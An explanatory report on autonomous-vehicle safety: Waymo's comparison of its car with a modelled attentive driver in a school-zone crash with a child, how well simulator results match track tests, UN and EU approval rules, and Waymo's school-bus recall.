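Waymo says in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* that its car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and slowed to under 6 mph (10 km/h) before hitting her. It adds that, according to its "peer-reviewed model", a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph (23 km/h). Waymo does not name the model, but it was probably NIEON, because *Nature Communications* did not accept the ReD paper until May.

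Hitting someone at 6 mph instead of 14 mph would lower the risk of serious or fatal injury from about 9 percent to about 3 percent, according to the injury formula given earlier. However, the study behind that formula excluded everyone under 16.

### A quarter of a second, or two miles an hour

Waymo's statement does not include the distance at which the girl appeared or the modelled driver's response time, but the speeds allow a rough calculation. Suppose that the car and the modelled driver both brake at 8 m/s², with full force from the start. From 17 mph (7.60 m/s), the distances they cover while braking are:

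down to 6 mph: (7.60² − 2.68²) / (2 × 8) = 3.16 m

down to 14 mph: (7.60² − 6.26²) / (2 × 8) = 1.16 m

The car therefore began braking 2.0 m sooner, which is 0.26 seconds at 7.60 m/s. Waymo is thus claiming that its car responded about a quarter of a second faster than an attentive person would. That is plausible, because a computer doesn't have to move a foot to a pedal. If the modelled driver also braked less hard, say at 5 m/s², the difference shrinks to 0.17 seconds.

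The 14 mph figure is sensitive to small errors in the driver's response time. A response a tenth of a second sooner would reduce the impact speed to about 12 mph, and one a tenth of a second later would raise it to 16 mph. Engström and colleagues' two annotators discussed their timings only when they differed by at least 0.3 seconds. Averaging over 36 conflicts reduces such errors, but it does not correct for differences between a braking car and a running child.

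The approach speed has an even larger effect. From 15 mph (6.71 m/s), a car braking at 8 m/s² needs 2.81 m to stop, which is less than the 3.16 m in which the Waymo slowed to 6 mph. It would also travel less far before the brakes took effect. With the same distance and delay, a Waymo approaching at 15 mph would therefore have stopped short of the girl, and one approaching at 16 mph would have stopped just short of her.

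If the human driver's delay is 0.75 seconds, the car's delay is 0.49 seconds and the girl appears 6.9 m ahead.

| Approach speed | Waymo's car | Attentive human driver |
|---|---|---|
| 17 mph | Hits her at 6 mph | Hits her at 14 mph |
| 15 mph | Stops 0.8 m short | Hits her at 9 mph |
| 13 mph | Stops 1.9 m short | Stops 0.4 m short |

A driver who took between half a second and a second to respond would have had to approach at no more than about 13 or 14 mph to stop in time. A person approaching at 13 mph would therefore have done better than the Waymo did at 17 mph, despite responding more slowly.

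These figures leave out how a different approach speed would have changed the timing of the encounter. A car that covered the last 12 m at 15 mph instead of 17 mph would have arrived 0.2 seconds later, and a child running at 3 m/s covers more than half a metre in that time. The girl came from the car's left and was already near its right-hand side, so she might have got across even if the car had not braked. With slightly different timing, she might instead have run into its side, or seen it and stopped.

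The figures also don't show that the car broke the 15 mph limit. If the girl appeared 6.9 m ahead, the car was about 5 m past the end of the 15 mph zone. It could have sped up from 15 to 17 mph in that distance with ordinary acceleration of about 1.2 m/s².

### Should a careful driver already have slowed down?

Waymo says the lower impact speed demonstrates the "material safety benefit" of its technology. Critics object to where the comparison starts. In Axios' *Robot vs. human*, Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies AV safety, argues that a careful and competent driver would have adjusted to the chaos of school drop-off and avoided the panic stop, or taken another route. He points out that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records.

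Waymo assumes a human driver who is already doing 17 mph beside the queue, and its conclusion is probably right for that driver. Koopman instead asks whether a careful driver would have been going that fast there. The table shows that slowing by 4 mph would have helped a human driver more than a computer's faster response did.

In Waymo's defence, 17 mph was already well below the limit, and many human drivers may pass that school faster. Critics are also judging the speed after learning that a child ran out. A driver who slowed to 13 mph beside every line of stopped vehicles would hold up traffic in much of the city. But slowing down here would have added a few seconds to the trip, and this was a school at drop-off time, where the car had just let a passenger out at the entrance. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) also mentions other children, a crossing guard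 and several double-parked vehicles nearby.

Recordings of human drivers could settle part of this dispute. Researchers could measure how fast people drive past queues outside schools at drop-off time, and give the modelled driver the speed of the more careful ones. They would still have to decide how careful the modelled driver should be, since basing it on the median driver would give a different pass mark from basing it on the most cautious tenth. The comparison would also have to begin before the child appeared, perhaps when the school or the queue came into view.

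### What the investigators and outsiders can check

Neither the NTSB nor NHTSA appears to have published a conclusion from its inquiry by early December 2026. The NTSB's preliminary report of March 3 does not determine a probable cause. NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation on January 28, covering an estimated 3,067 vehicles. The agency is asking whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given the school, the time of day and the children nearby, which is much closer to Koopman's question than to Waymo's. NHTSA is also examining how the cars are meant to behave around school zones, whether they keep to speed limits there, and what this car did after the impact.

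Outsiders can check Waymo's methods more easily than they can check its figure of 14 mph. Engström and colleagues describe the response-time model in detail, and the code for the 2026 model is public under a licence that allows research but not commercial use. But peer review of a model does not cover each later use of it. To reproduce the Santa Monica result, a researcher would need the distance at which the girl became visible, her path and speed, and the response time and braking that Waymo gave the modelled driver.

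Missy Cummings, a former NHTSA adviser who now heads a robotics centre at George Mason University, told Axios that Waymo should share its video, including footage of what the girl was doing before she emerged. The NTSB has video from the car and from a school security camera. If its final report gives the girl's distance from the car and the car's speed at each moment, as its report on the Tempe crash did, anyone can redo the comparison using their own assumptions about the human driver.

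## Do results from tracks and simulators hold on the road?

Researchers can't directly test whether a car that avoids a simulated child would also avoid a real one, because they would have to send a child into the road. Instead, they run the same encounters in a simulator and on a track, with the same driving software, and check whether the results agree. This comparison doesn't show whether the results hold on the street, where people's movements aren't planned in advance.

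### Running the same encounter in two places

The simplest way to compare two tests is by outcome, such as whether the car hit the pedestrian in both. A careful comparison also covers the car's path and speed, and the reason for each failure, because outcomes can match by coincidence. For example, the simulated car might hit the pedestrian because it braked too weakly, and the real car because it failed to detect the dummy. Engineers who fixed the simulated fault would then leave the real one in place.

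Researchers also need several runs in each place to judge how close a match to expect. If the closest distance between car and dummy ranges from 3 to 8 m over several track runs, a simulated distance of 5 m agrees with them. If the track runs range only from 3.0 to 3.2 m, the simulator is wrong.

Testers can also recreate a real event, as Thatcham Research did with the Tempe crash. The encounter is then realistic, but testers have only one real outcome to compare their results with.

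### A hesitant pedestrian in California

Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, compared simulator tests with track tests that used a pedestrian dummy. Their car was a Lincoln with lidar, running Apollo 3.5, an open-source driving system from Baidu. The track was GoMentum Station in Concord, California, which the team recreated in detail in the simulator from lidar scans and tens of thousands of photographs.

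In the scenario, the car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian crosses at 1 m/s, stops partway and then walks on. The researchers varied when the pedestrian set off (7 to 15 seconds after the car started moving), how far the pedestrian walked before stopping (4 to 7 m) and how long the pedestrian paused (1 to 3 seconds). They called a run unsafe if the centre of the pedestrian came within 2.5 m of the centre of the car. The car's front bumper is 2.1 m from its centre, so at that limit the centre of a pedestrian directly ahead would be 40 cm from the bumper.

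The team simulated 1,294 variations, and about 2 percent were unsafe. They chose seven to run on the track: two unsafe, three "marginal" (safe, but with timings similar to unsafe ones) and two clearly safe. They ran these seven 23 times in all.

| Result in simulation | Cases | Track runs | Unsafe on the track | Safe on the track |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| Marginal | 3 | 10 | 1 | 9 |
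| Clearly safe | 2 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

On the track, 62.5 percent of the runs of scenarios the car had failed in simulation were unsafe, including one in which it hit the dummy, and 93.3 percent of the runs of scenarios it had passed were safe. These percentages come from a small number of runs. Even if the 15 runs of passed scenarios were independent, the true share of unsafe ones could be anywhere from 0.2 to 32 percent.

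### Why a false pass is worse than a false alarm

Engineers waste time on false alarms, which are cases that fail in simulation but are safe in reality, though they usually discover the error when they investigate. They have little reason to re-examine a false pass, a case that is safe in simulation but dangerous in reality, so the fault can reach the street.

Simulated passes also far outnumber failures. In this study, about 26 of the 1,294 cases were unsafe and 1,268 were safe. If five in eight of the unsafe cases are dangerous in reality, the simulator correctly identified about 16. If only 1 percent of the safe cases are dangerous in reality, it missed about 13. At the rate of one in 15 seen on the track, it would have missed about 85, but that rate is probably too high for the whole set because most of the 15 runs tested marginal cases.

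In the one false pass, the simulated car stayed at least 5.85 m from the pedestrian, but in the first track run the car came within 1.94 m, a very near miss. In two more runs of the same case, the closest distances were 6.36 m and 5.73 m, close to the simulated value, so a crew that ran the case only once could easily have missed the danger.

A large margin in simulation gave little assurance of safety on the track either. The case with the near miss had the largest simulated distance of the three marginal cases, larger than the 5.45 m in one of the clearly safe cases, but its timing was similar to that of the failures. This is a good reason to test some simulated passes on the track, especially those with timings close to a failure.

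### Did the car fail for the same reasons?

Fremont and colleagues replayed the recordings of the six unsafe track runs to find the likely causes.

| Likely cause | Runs | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | 4 | The car switched between giving way and going first |
| Prediction | 1 | The software expected the pedestrian to walk around the car |
| Detection | 1 | The software failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second, and the car hit the dummy |

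The researchers did not diagnose the simulated failures in the same way as the track failures, so some of the five failures that recurred on the track may have had different causes in the simulator. If so, 62.5 percent overstates how well the simulator predicted them.

The researchers also simulated four track runs five more times each, using the actual timings from the track. They measured how far two drives differed in position and timing, on a scale that combines metres and seconds. Averaged over a whole drive, the real and simulated paths differed by 0.9 to 1.4, while repeated simulations differed from each other by only 0.2 to 0.4. Variation in the software therefore explains only part of the gap. At the worst moment, the real and simulated paths differed by 5 to 11, with the largest difference in the run that ended in a collision. The team concluded that the simulator was good enough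 to suggest track tests but not to guarantee how the real car would behave.

These results are old, since Apollo 3.5 dates from January 2019, and newer work updates them only in part. The 2025 comparison in Berlin between a test bench and a proving ground involved a real cyclist, but at walking pace and never on a collision course. In the 2026 tests from Michigan, a simulated car running Autoware often hit pedestrians, while a Tesla on a track stopped for a child dummy. Because the two cars used different driving systems, these results can't show how well the simulator predicts what happens on the track.

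Such comparisons tend to be small partly because track tests require so much time and staff. At GoMentum Station, about eight people spent half a day setting up the tests and another half day completing around 25 runs. Trying all 1,294 cases once would have taken 220 to 320 hours, at 10 to 15 minutes per run.

### Where the differences come from

Several kinds of error can make a simulated encounter differ from a real one, and the California tests give examples of most of them.

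- Sensing: the simulated lidar may return fewer points than a real one, on top of the differences in rendered images.
- Vehicle dynamics: the simulated car turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator did not properly model a slight uphill slope.
- Timing: Apollo ran on different computers in the car and in the simulator. On the track, a person also started the dummy by hand when a countdown ended.
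- Human behaviour: the dummy followed the same script in both places, so the comparison could not reveal this kind of error at all.

The timing error was probably large. The countdown began when the car set off, about 8 to 12 seconds before the pedestrian moved. If the car took 5 percent longer than expected to reach the junction, the encounter would be mistimed by about half a second. Such errors may help explain why the closest distance in one case ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 m over five track runs.

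The lack of real human behaviour in track tests and simulations matters most when researchers apply the results to public roads, since a simulator could match track results perfectly and still be wrong about real traffic.

### How small errors add up

Individually harmless errors can combine to cause a collision. Suppose a simulated car is travelling at 40 km/h when a pedestrian steps out 16 m ahead. The car begins to brake after 0.5 seconds, slows at 7 m/s² and stops 1.6 m short of the pedestrian. The table shows what happens if the real encounter differs slightly.

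| Difference in the real encounter | Result |
|---|---|
| None | Stops 1.6 m short |
| The detector recognises the pedestrian 0.1 s later | Stops 0.5 m short |
| The onboard computer takes 0.1 s longer | Stops 0.5 m short |
| The pedestrian steps out 0.1 s later, when the car is closer | Stops 0.5 m short |
| The brakes are 10 percent weaker | Stops 0.6 m short |
| All four together | Hits the pedestrian at 21 km/h |

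Any two of these differences are enough to cause a collision. An engineer who checked the detector, the computer, the pedestrian model and the brakes separately might accept each error as small and still end up with a simulator in which a dangerous car passes the test.

Errors can also cancel out and make an inaccurate simulator look accurate. Suppose the simulated detector is 0.1 seconds too slow, but the simulated brakes slow the car at 7 m/s² instead of the real 6.3 m/s². At 40 km/h, the simulated and real stopping distances differ by only about 13 cm, but at 60 km/h the simulated car stops half a metre shorter. A simulator that matches the track at one speed may underestimate the stopping distance at another. Comparing the moment of detection, the start of braking and the deceleration separately would reveal both errors.

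The choice of scenarios can also mislead, even if every run is accurate. In California, the researchers left some simulated failures out of the track tests because the equipment could not easily reproduce the pedestrian's late start. They also tested only one junction, one turn and one walking speed, with no cyclists, so their percentages can't be turned into a failure rate for city driving. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) addresses the wider question of what passing a set of scenarios proves.

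### Experimental twins

A digital twin is a simulated copy of a real place. In *Introduction of the Experimental Twin for Real-World Testing of CAVs*, Margreiter, Ilic and Joshi (2024) propose adding a physical copy, which they call an experimental twin, for testing connected and automated vehicles (CAVs). Testers rebuild the layout of a real junction on a test ground and use the same layout in a simulator.

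Their test ground near Munich is a paved area of 105 by 80 m with movable traffic lights, road markings, kerbs, artificial buildings and hedges in planters. Twelve lidar sensors watch it from several angles, so that an obstacle in front of one sensor doesn't hide a cyclist from all of them. A test goes roughly like this:

1. The team gets the plan of a junction from the city and checks that vehicles can make the turns.
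2. They turn the plan into a digital map and simulate traffic on it.
3. People try the simulated junction in laboratory simulators. The centre has simulators for pedestrians, bicycles, cargo bikes, e-scooters and wheelchairs as well as cars.
4. The crew builds the junction on the test ground and runs the same scenarios there.
5. The team uses the measurements to correct the simulation, and then tries the new technology on a section of public road.

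Researchers could find the source of an error by comparing results from a real junction, a physical copy of it and a simulation. If the simulation's results differ from those of the physical copy, something is probably wrong with the simulator's models of the vehicles, sensors or people. If those two sets of results match each other but not those from the real junction, both the simulation and the copy probably lack something found on the street, such as crowds or impatient drivers.

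Margreiter and colleagues distinguish relative validity, how well a simulation reproduces particular aspects of reality, from absolute validity, its overall accuracy. They expect experimental twins to have higher absolute validity than simulations alone. This is plausible because a physical copy has real tyres and sensors, but the paper describes a concept and a site, with no measured comparison.

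The size of the site also limits the tests. A car that accelerates at 2 m/s² needs 48 m to reach 50 km/h and about 28 m to stop from that speed, with a one-second delay before braking. That leaves just over two seconds of steady driving in which a pedestrian could judge the car's approach. The site is better suited to tests with turning vehicles and slow traffic.

### What the UN rules require

Regulators increasingly accept simulated evidence, provided the manufacturer shows that the simulator is credible. On June 24, 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), the vehicle must drive at least as well as a competent human. The manufacturer must support this with simulation, track tests, road trials and an audited safety management system. After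 release, it must keep monitoring the vehicles and reporting on their performance.

The manufacturer combines this evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle is safe enough to sell. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's commentary on the draft, notes that the rules set no single performance figure that every vehicle must reach. This makes sense for systems that work in very different places, but it means that two authorities could reach different conclusions from the same simulated results.

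The authorities also assess the credibility of track tests, road tests and simulators, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. The hand-started dummy in California shows why track tests need this check. The EU's 2022 rules list five properties of a simulation to examine: what it can do, how accurately it reproduces measured data, how sound its data and algorithms are, what training its users need, and how well it suits the assessment.

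A single overall match with reality would not be enough to validate a simulator for encounters with pedestrians and cyclists. Checking simulated brakes against measured stopping distances, for example, would not show that the simulated lidar registers a child in a dark coat as real lidar would, or that simulated pedestrians accept the same gaps in traffic as real ones.

Regulators were still working on this point shortly before the vote. A proposed amendment of June 10, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, would require manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of every set of simulation tools. A simulator validated only in dry weather would then be weak support for claims about pedestrians in the rain. In April, the European Commission had also proposed explaining how assessors choose their own confirmatory tests. Assessors could base these tests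 on the manufacturer's safety claims and run some virtually, but GlobalAutoRegs reports that the virtual tests should stay within what the tools can do.

### Which rules are in force?

The UN adopted two versions because countries regulate vehicles under two different treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that recognise each other's vehicle approvals, including EU members, Japan and the United Kingdom. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is for countries that write the rules into their own law, including the United States and China.

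UN News reported in June that the rules would enter into force in about a month, but Regulation No. 185 was still pending in early December 2026. According to a United Nations notice (2026), the Secretary-General received the draft on July 28. The draft counts as adopted unless enough countries object within six months of the notice, so it can't take effect before late January 2027.

The global regulation has no effect in a country until that country adopts it. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), China's representative told the UN working group in January that China already has a national regulation based on the draft but more detailed.

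The EU has had its own approval rules for automated vehicles since 2022. According to their text on EUR-Lex, tests alone are not enough for such complex systems, and the manufacturer must also document that the system poses no unreasonable risk to occupants or other road users in the relevant scenarios. This requirement covers pedestrians and cyclists but sets no separate pass mark for them. The Commission amended the rules in March 2026, changing how authorities assess vehicles and adding an annex on automated parking (European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026)).

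The EU scheme began with a limit of 1,500 registrations a year for each type of vehicle, according to an account of its revision on Europalov, a Norwegian site on EU law. Such a limit slows the spread of vehicles with problems that testing missed. The Commission argues that technology and regulation have developed enough since 2022 to allow large-scale use.

### How the United States differs

In the United States, vehicles don't need federal approval before they are sold. Carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and NHTSA can investigate and seek a recall if it later suspects a defect. A company can therefore put an automated vehicle on the road without first showing a federal agency how well its simulator results match track results, although states may set their own conditions.

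This could change, but it does not have to. In its *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), NHTSA asked the public whether the UN draft was technically feasible, whether it conflicted with US standards and how it would affect innovation. Countries that have signed the treaty are expected to start their own process for adopting all or part of a global regulation, but they can decline if they explain why in writing. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), NHTSA sent the UN working group a document in October 2026 with possible chapters on validation with advanced test methods, remote assistance and monitoring after release.

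The American system gives companies more freedom to improve their vehicles quickly, but it relies more on someone noticing faults once the vehicles are in traffic.

### The cars that stopped for school buses and then drove on

In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and stay stopped while children get on or off. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped or slowed for a bus and then drove past it too early. Waymo recalled the software that December.

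Waymo explains the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars had a feature that kept them out of the way of priority vehicles such as buses. On August 20, 2025, the company released software with a new method of predicting other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus could classify itself as blocking the bus and drive on to clear the way.

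The fault came from combining the old feature, which had not caused this behaviour before, with better prediction, which would normally make a car safer around people. The car could have passed a test that checked only whether it stopped for the bus, because the mistake came afterwards. To catch it, a tester would have had to place the bus so that the car seemed to be in its way, then keep the scenario running until the bus turned off its lights.

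| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| August 20 | Waymo releases the software |
| Mid-September | Most of the fleet has it |
| September 22 | First known case, found by Waymo's monitoring |
| October | Engineers identify the cause |
| October 17 | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| November 5 to 17 | Waymo installs the fix |
| December 10 | Waymo files the recall, covering 3,067 vehicles |

The fix came eight weeks after the first known case. Waymo reported 12 citations for passing buses but no collisions related to the fault. It also noted that the cars could still detect and avoid people while passing. That lowers the risk, but a child who steps out from in front of a bus may appear too late for any car to stop.

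Waymo wrote in the filing that it installed the fix after "successful validation", but did not describe the tests. On November 9, 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 vehicles to find out whether the fix was adequate, because most of the reported incidents had happened after Waymo said it was complete. The school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 violations and schools in Atlanta six, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). In one Austin case, a car stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was crossing the street.

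Later incidents may have different causes. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes one in Austin on January 12, 2026. An empty Waymo stopped correctly for a bus that was picking up students, then prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to confirm whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody crashed. The NTSB has not yet determined the cause.

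The software had stopped the car and sent the right question to a remote assistant, so it might have passed if tested alone in simulation or on a track. To find this weakness, testers would have to include remote assistants and give them the same picture, time and distractions they have at work.

Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March 2026, according to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (St-Pierre, 2026). This is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run. Citations also undercount the problem, since the first known case in September 2025 did not lead to one.
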